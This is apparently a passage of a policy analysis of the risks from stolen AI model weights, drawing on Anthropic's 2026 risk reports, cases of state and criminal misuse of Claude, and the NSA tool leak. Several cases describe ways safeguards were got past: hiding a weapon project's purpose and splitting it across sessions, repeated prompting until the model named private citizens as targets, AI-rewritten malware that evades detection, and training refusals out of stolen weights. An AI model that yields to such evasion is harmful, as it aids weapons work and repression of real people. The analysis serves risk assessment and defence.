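The group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent on average, plus or minus 13 points, against 25 percent for the control group. Anthropic reports this as an uplift of 2.53 times. The group with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 percent, an uplift of 1.70 times. Every participant who used Opus 4 still made critical errors that would have made the plan fail.

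Anthropic's threshold for requiring stronger protection was 2.8 times the control group's score. The Opus 4 result was below that, but its margin of error runs from about 2 to 3 times, even before allowing for uncertainty in the control group's score. The trial therefore could not establish whether the model had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic had already chosen to protect it as if it had.

The figure of 2.53 compares scores for written plans, so it is not a value for u. Even if the chance of a successful attack rose by the same ratio, u would depend on the chance of success without the model. The model would add about 0.15 percentage points to a chance of 1 in 1,000, and about 15 to a chance of 1 in 10. If the critical errors would defeat nearly every attempt, the true u for that model could be close to zero.

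The trial also tested an older model. Anthropic did not repeat it for Opus 4.6, because it reserves these expensive trials for weaker models that might not need the stronger protection. This makes sense for deciding on safeguards, since a model that gets them anyway doesn't need a trial. It is much less helpful for estimating the harm from a theft, because thieves are likely to want the best model, which has no trial result.

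Anthropic acknowledges "significant uncertainty" about the risk. It doesn't know how skilled the misusers would be, and it has to test harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks. Experts also disagree about how large an obstacle tacit knowledge is, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. If the obstacle is large, a good written plan would do little to help a novice.

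Brent and McKelvey (2025), both of RAND, argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that developers rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as an obstacle, and that safety assessments based on it may create a false sense of security. One of their cases, a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb, shows that a determined person can sometimes acquire practical skills that others expect him to lack. The case is weaker evidence about biological weapons, which require different skills.

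### New weapons, where the misuser may also be a good thief

The second weapons threat Anthropic considers involves "moderately resourced" teams, including those with expert support, that try to develop weapons far more damaging than known ones. The company has secret weapons programmes in mind and cites US government evidence that some exist.

This changes the relation between theft and misuse. A lone actor who wants a known weapon probably can't steal a model, but a government with a weapons programme may also have an intelligence service that can steal one. For such a government, e and m may both be high, and then only a low u keeps the risk down.

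In February, Anthropic rated this risk as low, "but with substantial uncertainty". It based the rating on the limited abilities of Opus 4.6, and the only current safeguard it listed was continued monitoring of its models' abilities. It had not yet extended its strongest filters to all the relevant uses, partly because that could hinder a great deal of beneficial biology.

The evidence on the model's ability was mixed. In one trial, experts with PhDs used the model to plan a difficult laboratory project, and their plans contained an average of 5.6 critical failures. Anthropic treats an average of 1.8 or more as grounds for ruling out the higher level of danger. Specialists who questioned the model for two days generally found that it sped up research but did not consistently produce original ideas. But it scored above human experts on some computational biology tests.

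A thief might also have a more capable model than the one Anthropic tested. Anthropic removed some material from the training data to make the model less dangerous, and it thinks a sophisticated thief could plausibly undo this by retraining the weights. Tests of the hosted model would then understate u for the class most likely to hold a copy. Estimates of the risk from theft should therefore use tests of a model retrained in the same way.

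An argument from limited ability works against every attacker, because if the model can't help, it doesn't matter who has it. But the argument gets weaker as models improve, and once it fails, the security has to stop attackers whom Anthropic had put out of scope.

### The August correction

Anthropic's second report came out on 14 August 2026 and covered events up to 15 July. It raised the rating for known weapons from very low to low, and retroactively changed the February rating to low, because a route was missing from February's list.

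The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on contractor traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. The contractors work for outside firms that Anthropic pays, and they talk to its models and judge the answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the record of what they would have flagged.

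Anthropic admitted that many of the firms could not have screened out even the weaker kind of misuser, and that one could probably have got hired. Afterwards it had a model check what the workers had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. A misuser would also have had to find out that the filters were off. But the February rating had depended on low exposure for weak actors. Anthropic thought these actors would need a rare jailbreak or a stolen model to get unfiltered access, which they could instead have gotten through a job application.

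Anthropic could close the gap and examine the old conversations because none of these workers held a copy of the weights, but it could do neither after a theft. The company also concluded that it probably had more undiscovered problems of this kind than it had thought, which is a reason to widen the range around any estimate of exposure, including the chance of theft.

### A narrower threshold for new weapons

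The August rating for new weapons was still low, again with substantial uncertainty, but the argument for it had changed. In February, the threshold for stronger measures was a model's ability to "significantly help" threat actors develop such weapons, and Anthropic said that its models lacked that ability. On 26 May, Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern".

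The new wording appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. A model now crosses the threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. This means a well-resourced team must be able to use the model for work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

According to The Next Web, the August report says that Anthropic's models may give significant uplift to the relevant actors but do not meet the new threshold. Such a model might well have met the threshold as previously worded. "Low" in August therefore seems to describe a model that may help, whereas in February it described one that could not help enough to matter, so who steals the model matters much more in the August case.

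thezvi accepts that replacing a scarce expert is a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that path. The critic also thinks that a company should face a much higher bar for changing its rules when a model may be about to trigger them. Anthropic's stated reason is that the new wording fits the danger better. It might, since almost any good research assistant helps a biologist "significantly". But a team could also benefit from many smaller kinds of help, none of which replaces a leading specialist.

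The August report also put numbers on a successful attack with a new weapon. As thezvi relates them, they are:

- a 1 to 10 percent chance that each threat actor makes a serious attempt
- a 1 to 10 percent chance that an attempt produces a weapon much worse than COVID-19
- a 5 to 20 percent chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or lets it escape.

Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. The overall estimates are 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what ten such actors would produce. The high end is about 0.2 percent a year, which is a large risk. The February report cites an estimate that COVID-19 did about $16 trillion of harm to the United States alone, so a 0.2 percent yearly chance of an equal disaster means an expected loss of $32 billion a year.

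The critic finds several steps too optimistic, because governments have attempted such programmes before, laboratories have had accidents, and the chance of success ought to depend on how much AI helps. The critic also objects that taking the top of a range is not very cautious when the whole model behind it may be wrong.

The three steps contain no term for exposure, so a planner estimating the risk from theft has to add one. Suppose ten programmes each have a 10 percent chance of attempting to build a weapon, the stolen model raises the chance of success from 1 to 5 percent, and a finished weapon has a 20 percent chance of use in a decade. If all ten had the model, it would add 10 × 0.10 × 0.04 × 0.20, or 0.8 percentage points of risk per decade. If only the three programmes best at theft had it, it would add 0.24 points. The figure would be lower still if those three already had the best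 scientists and gained less from the model.

### Weight security in the two reports

Both 2026 reports kept states out of scope, but Anthropic no longer relied on its 2025 argument that states would gain little from the model. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that defending against such attackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". A planner who thought states would find the model useful could dispute the 2025 argument. The new reason implies that planners should assume a determined state could steal the model.

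The August report repeats the exclusions. The ai.rud.is post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's reading of the report, adds that according to Anthropic no frontier developer can yet stop these attackers. The company expects the problem to get harder because it is spreading its models over more computing providers, some with less mature security, and because the attackers' abilities are improving faster than the defences.

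Anthropic also expects theft to become more attractive as it closes the other routes. Stricter checks on customers, better monitoring and defences against copying a model through its answers all make it harder for attackers to get what they want from the hosted service, so a capable attacker may try to steal the weights instead. Safeguards on the service can therefore reduce exposure to weak actors while increasing the number of strong actors who attempt theft. A planner who revises the estimate for one group should also revisit the estimate for the other.

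Anthropic lists ten security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave and a second employee's approval for access to the weights. The August report attaches caveats to six of the ten, but ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic redacted the caveats and did not identify the six. Attackers could exploit such details, but without them an outside reader cannot judge whether the controls would stop the criminals and corporate spies in scope.

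The blogger thezvi praises Anthropic for stating the exclusions openly but is less forgiving about "Model 2", an unreleased model disclosed in the August report that is somewhat more capable than anything Anthropic sells. thezvi thinks its theft would be "extremely bad", yet Anthropic still does not claim that it could stop a state from stealing it. Keeping Model 2 off the market prevents customers from misusing it but does not protect it from a thief who can reach the company's servers.

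Both critics also point out that the four threats do not include cyberattacks. There is an argument for leaving them out, since Anthropic chose threats that combine very large damage with a clear role for AI. But the states most likely to steal a model may have a more immediate use for it in hacking than in biology. A reader who takes the four ratings as the total risk from theft would miss that use.

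No outsider has publicly checked the claims about theft either. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research, which is a different subject. The trust that helps govern Anthropic could have asked for an outside review of the August report but did not. In October, as it began to run more of its own facilities, Anthropic (2026) added goals for the physical security of its data centres and the security of its computing platform. These goals address part of the complaint, but they will not reduce exposure until the company meets them.

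### What the policy recommends for each threat

The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations on theft depend on who might misuse the model.

| Threat | Whom the safeguards should stop | Recommended weight security | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | Individuals and relatively small teams | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Keep or improve its present protections |
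| New weapons | Well-resourced and well-staffed teams | Roughly RAND's SL4 | Apply present protections to more uses, and advise governments on early detection |
| Automated research | Any team, including those with the backing of top-tier states, and malicious insiders | Roughly SL4 | Ambitious security research, and full logging of important AI development work |

For known weapons, the recommended security is weaker than what Anthropic already has. Central control over outside software and updates is one example of a suitable precaution. Yet the stated aim is that small teams should not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe "via theft of model weights", and the policy does not limit this to theft by the teams themselves. Precautions against opportunists would not stop a small team from using a model that a state had stolen and then lost.

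Anthropic's recommended level for new weapons depends on the strongest plausible attacker outside a credible safety regime. This comes close to judging exposure separately for each class of attacker. But the recommendation does not yet apply to Anthropic's models because they have not crossed the new threshold, though they may already help the relevant teams.

The standard for automated research is harder to reconcile with RAND's scale. SL4 is not meant to stop top-priority operations by the strongest states, and a model that could speed up a country's AI research would be an obvious target for such an operation. SL4 is therefore enough only if those states choose not to mount one, or if they belong to the safety regime and no longer count as threats.

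Anthropic's commitment to follow these recommendations applies only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Its strongest commitments on theft therefore depend on its competitors. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. In an earlier article, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objected that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

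### Whether members of a safety regime can ignore each other as thieves

The policy adds that actors under a credible industry-wide safety regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". If two rival countries joined a regime that enforced Anthropic's recommendations, a developer in one would no longer have to defend its weights against the other's intelligence service. The developer could then build to SL4 and avoid the much greater cost of SL5, provided the strongest attacker outside the regime could mount only OC4 operations.

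The idea behind the exemption is sensible. Membership should lower m, because a member that stole the model would still have to follow the rules on using it. Members would probably also have strong models of their own, which would give them less reason to steal. Membership does not make a state worse at stealing, so e stays the same or even rises as developers relax their security. The exemption might also encourage states to join, since they could save money on security and stop treating each other as enemies.

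A signatory state can still lose a copy it has stolen. In the known-weapon case from the worked estimate, most of the risk came from the chance that the states' copy would spread to everyone else. That risk would be just as large if the state that lost the copy were a member in good standing.

A strict regime could reduce that risk by requiring its members to guard every model well, including any they had stolen. But a member would be least likely to show inspectors a copy it had secretly stolen. The exemption would be safer if the regime also banned theft between members and could detect it, but the policy does not explicitly require either.

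A state can also leave the regime and keep any model weights it took while developers were treating it as harmless. Developers could then rebuild their defences, but they could not get the weights back. This may not matter much if the model will be obsolete in a year, but if it can do AI research, a single theft could help the state build the model's successors.

One threat from automated research is a sudden shift in the balance of power between countries, which safety rules may do little to prevent. A member could follow every rule on weapons and still use a rival's stolen model to gain a military or economic lead. Each government would therefore probably keep treating the other as a threat, whatever the policy allowed its developers to assume.

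Much therefore depends on whether a regime counts as "credible", and the policy does not specify who would decide this. No international regime of this kind exists yet, so the clause does not remove any state from the list of possible thieves.

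## What states and other groups have done with AI models

Any state with a capable intelligence service might still steal a model, so a planner has to judge what each would do with one. Some of the best evidence is what states and other groups have already done with models they reached through ordinary or stolen accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, not typical ones. Only one, a case of distillation, involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos.

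### What six groups wanted and what the model added

One operator, a Russian speaker whose methods match those of the state-linked hacking group Midnight Blizzard, wanted intelligence about Ukraine and its drones. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts, and stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. Claude mostly made the work faster. When a security product recognised the operator's malware, AI agents rewrote it until nothing detected it. Defenders normally slow an attacker by learning to recognise its tools, and the rewriting made this much less effective.

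A cell in northern Yemen that already had hardware and expertise used Claude in place of software engineers to develop guided weapons. It was working on a rocket that homes in on its target, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. One instance of Claude wrote guidance code, another did research and a third reviewed the code. Claude's safeguards blocked many requests, but the cell hid the software's purpose and split the work across sessions. It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to find out why.

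Governments have used Claude in place of staff to monitor their critics. In Mali, one consultant used it to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. A Chinese intelligence unit that monitors religious groups once had many teams of analysts and now produces thousands of investigations a month from one office. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said AI was making state surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

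The aims of a group in Changsha, China, are harder to establish. At least two of its members were undergraduates, and one was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. They targeted about 50 organisations and had AI agents search for flaws in security products around the clock. In one month, one workflow found more than a dozen possible "zero-days", which are flaws unknown to the product's maker. Anthropic calls the operation espionage, and some of what the group collected matched the interests of Chinese intelligence, but Anthropic does not name a government employer.

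The criminals in the report wanted money, and Anthropic suspects they belong to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One affiliate broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of the supplier's customers. The affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work.

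A lone French-speaking activist wanted to expose the supporters of a political movement. The activist ran Claude on stolen access keys for a month, attacking 42 organisations and breaking into at least 14. The activist then built a search engine, loaded it with tens of millions of leaked records, and published a service where anyone could search by name for people linked to the movement.

None of the six set out to kill large numbers of people, though a working missile could do so. The states wanted information, control over their critics and military strength. This supports a low value of m, the number of serious attempts a year, for mass-casualty attacks by states, and a high value for spying and repression. A planner therefore needs a separate m for each kind of harm.

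Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) found that attackers had moved from using AI to save time to deploying malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs. The May 2026 edition described attackers using AI on an industrial scale. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told Congress that attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used AI agents at every stage from scouting a target to removing its data, and that fairly unskilled criminals were selling AI-written ransomware. Meserole runs an association funded by the leading developers, and these accounts rely heavily on what companies can see from their own systems.

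### What a record of banned accounts leaves out

Anthropic's report includes only users who were caught on a service that the company monitors, so careful users are likely to be missing. For illustration, if monitoring caught 40 percent of careless groups and 4 percent of careful ones, a report that listed 20 careless groups and two careful ones would mean that there were about 50 of each.

A state running stolen weights on its own computers would not appear in such a report, so published cases can't show whether any state is doing this. Chinese police units and Russian propagandists still use ordinary accounts, but that is weak evidence that their governments have no stolen copies. An intelligence service that had one would probably guard it closely and might never tell a city police department.

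The report does contain glimpses of activity outside any developer's control:

- The Malian system runs on local models, so banning the consultant's account stopped further engineering help but not the surveillance.
- The Yemeni cell had built an offline toolkit for simulating flights without Claude.
- A Chinese defence researcher, who was writing software to plan attacks on air defences, ran a separate model on an internal network and connected the software to it.

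The requests that Claude refused may be a better guide to the danger of a stolen copy than the ones it accepted, since a thief can train refusals out. An operator working for Russian interests in the Central African Republic asked the model to name real people as militants, which would have drawn security forces to them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. A China-based operator recruiting informants against Uyghur fighters in Syria asked for help with covert interrogation, which Claude also refused. In another Chinese case, Claude refused to write a report on suppressing dissent, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens to target. People like these would be at greater risk if the same users had a model that never refused.

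### Why states may be less likely to attempt mass killing

A government that killed thousands of people abroad with a pathogen could face war if investigators traced the attack to it. An enemy could strike its territory, armed forces and leaders. A lone attacker who expects to die has much less to lose. By this argument, deterrence lowers m for states even if they have the most capable models.

States have a second reason for restraint, because a contagious disease can spread to their own population, soldiers and allies. A government is accountable for that harm in a way that an apocalyptic sect is not. This reason is weaker for a government that has secretly vaccinated its people, and it hardly applies to toxins, which don't spread from person to person.

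States also have experts, which lowers u, the model's uplift for a single attempt. The Soviet programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers. The U.S. State Department (2025), in its annual report on compliance with arms-control treaties, assesses that North Korea can already produce bacteria, viruses and toxins for use as weapons, and can edit genes. Such a programme would learn little from a model's instructions for growing a known pathogen.

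The argument seems sound for an open attack with a known contagious agent. It depends on the government wanting to survive, believing that others would trace the attack, and keeping control of its own weapons. If any of these conditions fails, a state with a stolen model becomes much more dangerous than its record suggests.

### Secret programmes and the limits of deterrence

The State Department's report gives the main public evidence that some governments want biological weapons. It assesses that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, and that Iran has not abandoned its intention to research such weapons. It is more cautious about China, saying that Chinese military medical institutions did research in 2024 with possible weapons uses, and that China has not shown that it dismantled an earlier programme.

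Much of the evidence is secret, and the United States, which makes the accusations, is a rival of all four countries. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised an earlier edition of the department's report for offering little evidence. Outsiders can check for chemical weapons more easily than for biological ones. The Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* reports that China says it dismantled a small offensive chemical programme, and that international inspectors had verified this in over 500 inspections by 2024. The treaty on biological weapons has no comparable inspectors. Its members are instead meant to exchange annual declarations, and just over 110 of the 186 filed one in 2024.

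Even if every allegation is true, a government with a weapons programme may not be planning an attack. It may want the weapon to deter others, or to keep an option open for a war it hopes to avoid. Deterrence discourages states from using such weapons much more than from developing them in secret. The allegations are therefore strong evidence that states are interested in these weapons, but only weak evidence that they would use them. A larger or faster programme could still cause harm through a laboratory accident or theft.

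Deterrence also depends on knowing who attacked. Anthropic describes a grant proposal to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause months of pain, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The virus circulates naturally, so investigators would struggle to tell a deliberate release from an ordinary outbreak. Small covert attacks are harder to deter than large ones. The U.S. State Department says North Korea has used poison pens to deliver chemical weapons and could use similar devices to deliver biological agents.

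### What staffed laboratories asked Claude to do

Anthropic's biology cases bear on the claim that states gain little from AI models because they already employ experts. Civilian researchers had written the chikungunya proposal, but a military institute was to carry out the work. Anthropic's filters blocked the request, which came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The company banned the accounts in May, but the platform's operator returned within days and later began sending sensitive questions to more permissive models.

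These scientists had laboratories, training and money, and still went to some trouble to get access to Claude. That suggests it gave them some uplift, although they may have wanted help with paperwork more than with biology. In a second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical, but its filters had limited the researcher to its weakest models. A customer of another reseller took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox, using the more capable Opus 5. The application proposed weakening a virus by deleting a gene, and Anthropic's filters did not block it.

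Doing several weeks' work in an hour is a real gain, but it is hard to convert into u. Faster paperwork barely changes a programme's chance of success if money and laboratory space set its pace, but the effect could be large if the programme is short of scientists who can plan experiments. The State Department thinks China could already use publicly available AI tools for work related to biological weapons, so the added risk from a stolen model depends on how much better it is than those tools.

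Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm or treat the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. In one 30-day period, it found about 35 research efforts linked to institutions of adversarial states, most of them ordinary civilian science. Klein said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya work into a weapon. The researchers may not know either. Most of Biopreparat's scientists thought they were doing basic or defensive work. Asking users about their purpose, or reading their messages, may therefore not reveal what the programme is for.

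### Repression, sabotage and war

An estimate limited to mass-casualty attacks leaves out the harmful uses for which states most clearly want AI, such as surveillance. Exposure, attempts and uplift can all be high for the same government when the harm is surveillance. An Iranian security organisation that used Claude as an analyst claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in one year. If a stolen model let it profile twice as many, more than 6,000 additional people would be harmed each year without any single event that would count as an attack.

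Military uses are also attractive because governments don't regard them as misuse. The Chinese air-defence researcher's software ranked radars, missile sites and command posts by how valuable and vulnerable they were. Partway through the project, the researcher changed the software's default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. An Iran-linked user compiled handbooks on US naval forces and catalogued known flaws in ships' satellite terminals and in industrial control systems. Neither case shows that an attack followed, but both suggest what a defence ministry might do with a better model that had no filters.

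Sabotage falls between espionage and war. A government can damage a power grid or water supply while denying responsibility, so it may be more willing to do this than to release a pathogen. Meserole thinks AI will make the most difference in attacks on small, poorly defended operators, including those in water, energy and healthcare, because automation makes them worth attacking. Each attack would probably do much less harm than a pandemic, but there could be many more of them.

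A planner who concludes that states are the less dangerous holders of a model should therefore say which harm they mean. Most states may well be less dangerous when the harm is a pandemic started on purpose, but a state is the most dangerous holder when the harm is repression or a military attack, and a lone actor could do little of either with the same model.

### Why "states" should be more than one class

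Skill at theft and willingness to cause mass harm vary independently among governments. The table lists some evidence of skill at theft alongside US allegations about biological weapons, which are only a rough guide to willingness to cause mass harm.

| Country | Evidence of ability to steal | US assessment of biological weapons work |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | State-aligned espionage against more than 20 organisations | Has an offensive programme |
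| North Korea | Large thefts of cryptocurrency | Has an offensive programme |
| China | State-backed hacking campaigns, some of them largely automated | Research of concern, and no proof that it ended its old programme |
| Iran | Malware and phishing, much of it aimed at Iranians | Has not abandoned its intention |
| Mali | Relied on a consultant to build its surveillance system | Not among the countries assessed |

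North Korea does not fit the description of states as skilled but restrained. It "probably stole $2 billion" in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to the US intelligence assessment quoted in New Kerala's *US Intel Warns*. Stealing money from an exchange is different from copying terabytes out of an AI company, but the patience, deception and skilled hackers it takes would help with both. By contrast, many governments with excellent intelligence services have no known interest in biological weapons.

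Averaging such states together gives the wrong answer. Suppose one state has an exposure of 0.9 and would make 0.001 attempts a year, while another has an exposure of 0.3 and would make 0.05. Multiplying each state's exposure by its attempts and adding the results gives about 0.016 expected attempts a year with the model. Using the average exposure and average number of attempts for both states gives 0.031, nearly twice as many. If the state that would make more attempts were also better at stealing the model, with the exposure of 0.9, the correct total would be 0.045, and the same averages would understate it by about a third.

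### Contractors and criminal proxies

States also act through people they don't employ. Anthropic assesses, with low confidence, that the operator recruiting informants in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security. It thinks a small team of freelancers in Russia designed a swarm of attack drones meant to choose targets and detonate without human approval. The team claimed to have received funding from the Russian defence ministry, but Anthropic could not verify this. Commercial firms in the report also sold surveillance tools and networks of fake accounts.

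States have used criminal gangs as well as contractors like these. In 2017, the US Justice Department charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, with directing and paying criminal hackers who broke into Yahoo. Prosecutors said one of the hackers also searched users' messages for credit card and gift card numbers for his own gain.

Proxies weaken the argument from deterrence, because a government can deny that it gave the order. They also make it harder to keep attacker classes apart. If an intelligence service lets a gang use its stolen model, the gang can use the state's access for its own aims. The service could limit this by handing over only finished products, such as a working exploit, or by running the model itself and passing on the answers. Giving a proxy the weights would be riskier for the service as well, since the service would have no more control over that copy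 than the developer has.

An estimate should therefore include the chance that a state deliberately shares its copy, separately from the chance that it loses one. A state that never loses a copy might still lend it to contractors regularly.

### Whether AI is removing the skill advantage of state hackers

All these estimates assume that attackers will keep roughly their current abilities. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* summarises the September report as showing that AI has removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. Anthropic itself makes a claim nearly as strong, that the main difference between criminal and state-sponsored groups is "no longer sophistication but intent".

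The activist's campaign is good evidence for this. A year earlier, it would probably have taken a team to attack 42 organisations, use a previously undocumented flaw in website software and build a searchable archive. In May 2026, Google reported a more technical example, the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. A criminal group wanted to use it to get past two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool and attack the tool's users on a large scale, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). The flaw was a hidden assumption in the login logic, a kind that ordinary security tools often miss, according to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026).

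In the same case, AI seems to have helped the group more with finding the flaw than with running a successful campaign. The group made errors in using the exploit, which probably hindered it. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says the company's early discovery may also have prevented the attack. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, thinks there are probably many more AI-built zero-days that nobody has traced. If so, the recorded failures may come from the less careful attackers.

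Anthropic also accepts that most of the attacks in its report were familiar ones that relied on stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and deceptive emails. AI made them faster and cheaper. This closes much of the gap between less and more capable attackers when the target is an average company, but it is much weaker evidence about a frontier developer that has blocked these common routes.

States keep advantages that have little to do with hacking skill. A language model doesn't give a gang a government's wiretaps, planted employees or protection from arrest. State hackers are also improving, as the Russian operator's self-repairing malware shows, and SaferAI's cyber estimates did not consistently favour weak attackers.

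Some of the supposedly weak attackers also had training. The students in Changsha were studying computing, and one had already interned at a security company, so their results with Claude don't show what a complete beginner could do. CyberScoop's summary is therefore too strong. AI has taken away much of the state's advantage in labour and some of its advantage in technical skill, but little of the advantage that comes from being a government.

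Another case in the report comes closest to a direct test against a frontier developer. A Russian-speaking criminal, who had previously attacked hotel booking and financial platforms, tricked an AI supplier's automated testing system into revealing its access keys. The attacker then tried small variations of the same method on about 30 AI companies in four days. The attacker wanted to use an unreleased Claude model, as another group did in April through a contractor, but more than a dozen approaches failed. Even so, criminals want the best models and can now try many suppliers with very little effort.

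### How quickly an exposure profile goes out of date

AI can raise exposure by helping attackers make more attempts as well as better ones. Suppose criminal groups make 20 serious attempts a year to steal a model's weights, each with an independent 0.1 percent chance of success. The model's exposure to these groups, meaning the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, is about 2 percent over a year. If AI lets them make 100 attempts and triples each attempt's chance of success, exposure rises to 1 − 0.997^100, or about 26 percent, even though the developer's security has not changed.

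Better tools for defenders could offset some or all of that increase, especially for developers, who have early access to the best models. The developers' suppliers may not have the staff to keep up. A model could then become more exposed at a company that hosts a copy, even while the developer's own network becomes harder to enter.

Meserole argues that the recent hacking abilities of AI models followed a trend that was already visible. Early in 2025, researchers predicted that the best score on a demanding software engineering test would reach 87 percent in early 2026. The leading models scored around 80 percent at the start of 2026, and Anthropic later reported 93 percent for Mythos. A planner can use such forecasts to set a date for revising the profile before attackers catch up.

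The routes to a model's weights will change at different speeds. AI could quickly make criminal groups better at finding software flaws or impersonating employees, but it may do little to help them bribe an engineer or enter a guarded building. A planner who estimated each route separately can raise only the figures for hacking and deception, while one who gave criminal groups a single score would have to guess it again.

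## The stolen NSA hacking tools, which passed from states to everyone

An exposure profile can also go out of date suddenly if someone publishes a capability that one state had kept to itself. The best-documented precedent for this onward transfer is the publication in 2016 and 2017 of hacking tools built by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service.

### How the tools got out

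In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted some of the tools online and offered the rest for sale, seeking about half a billion dollars in bitcoin. When Fortune (2016) reported on the auction, bidders had sent about $24. The group later gave material away, and on 8 April 2017 it published the password to one of its encrypted files, according to mnemonic (2017), a Norwegian security company.

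Later that month, the group released a large set of tools for attacking Windows computers. Symantec's *Buckeye*, a security company's investigation of another group that used related tools, lists some of the contents, including EternalBlue, an exploit (a program that uses a software flaw to break into a computer), and DoublePulsar, a backdoor through which an intruder can install more software.

The files date from around 2013, so whoever took them probably kept them secret for about three years. Schneier (2017), in *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?*, suggests that the first tools came from a staging server, an external machine where NSA hackers left tools ready for use. The later releases looked so different that Schneier thought they had other sources, including an internal NSA computer. De Tomas Colatin, in *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)*, mentions an employee's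 mistake as another possible explanation.

Two weeks after the Shadow Brokers appeared, the FBI raided the home of Harold Martin, an NSA contractor. Agents found about 50 terabytes of material in his house, his car and an unlocked shed, as Abdollah and Tucker (2019) report in *Mystery of NSA leak lingers as stolen document case winds up*. But the group kept publishing while Martin was in custody, and prosecutors never charged him with passing anything on. According to *Ghost hackers* (2026), the authorities have still not charged anyone with the leak.

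### WannaCry and NotPetya

Microsoft had released a patch in March 2017, a month before the Windows tools came out. Many owners had not installed it by 12 May, when a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread around the world, encrypting files and demanding a ransom. It locked more than 300,000 computers in 150 countries, according to MPR News' *U.S. says North Korea 'directly responsible' for 'WannaCry' ransomware attack* (2017), and disrupted British hospitals. The US homeland security adviser, Tom Bossert, wrote that it had "cost billions", as quoted in Reuters' *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’ for the WannaCry Cyber Attack* (2017).

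At a White House briefing that December, Bossert blamed the North Korean government and said intermediaries had carried out the attack on its behalf. He thought the attackers mainly wanted to cause havoc, because they earned little and paying the ransom did not unlock the files. The damage might have been worse if a programmer had not found a way to switch the program off.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. The British and American governments attributed it to the Russian military in February 2018. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports that 80 percent of the damage fell on Ukraine, but the Danish shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with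 Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware* puts the losses of just three victims at nearly $1 billion. One of them, a Pennsylvania hospital group, lost critical medical systems for about a week. No court has tested these allegations.

Anyone could download the tools, but governments carried out both attacks. Schneier thought North Korea probably couldn't have hacked the NSA itself. The leak therefore gave one state's tools to another state that was worse at stealing and more willing to cause indiscriminate damage. Transfer between states can thus matter even if no lone actor ever benefits. Russia's case is less clear, because if Russia was behind the Shadow Brokers, as many people suspect, it had the tools before the leak.

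It is also hard to say how much the leak added. When a reporter asked Bossert whether North Korea would have been much less able to carry out WannaCry without the published flaws, he didn't answer clearly and instead discussed how the US government decides which flaws to disclose. Later in the briefing, answering a different question, he said that the attackers had assembled their program from several sources and had not created all of it themselves. Schneier described EternalBlue as the exploit the attackers needed.

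### The Chinese group that had a related tool first

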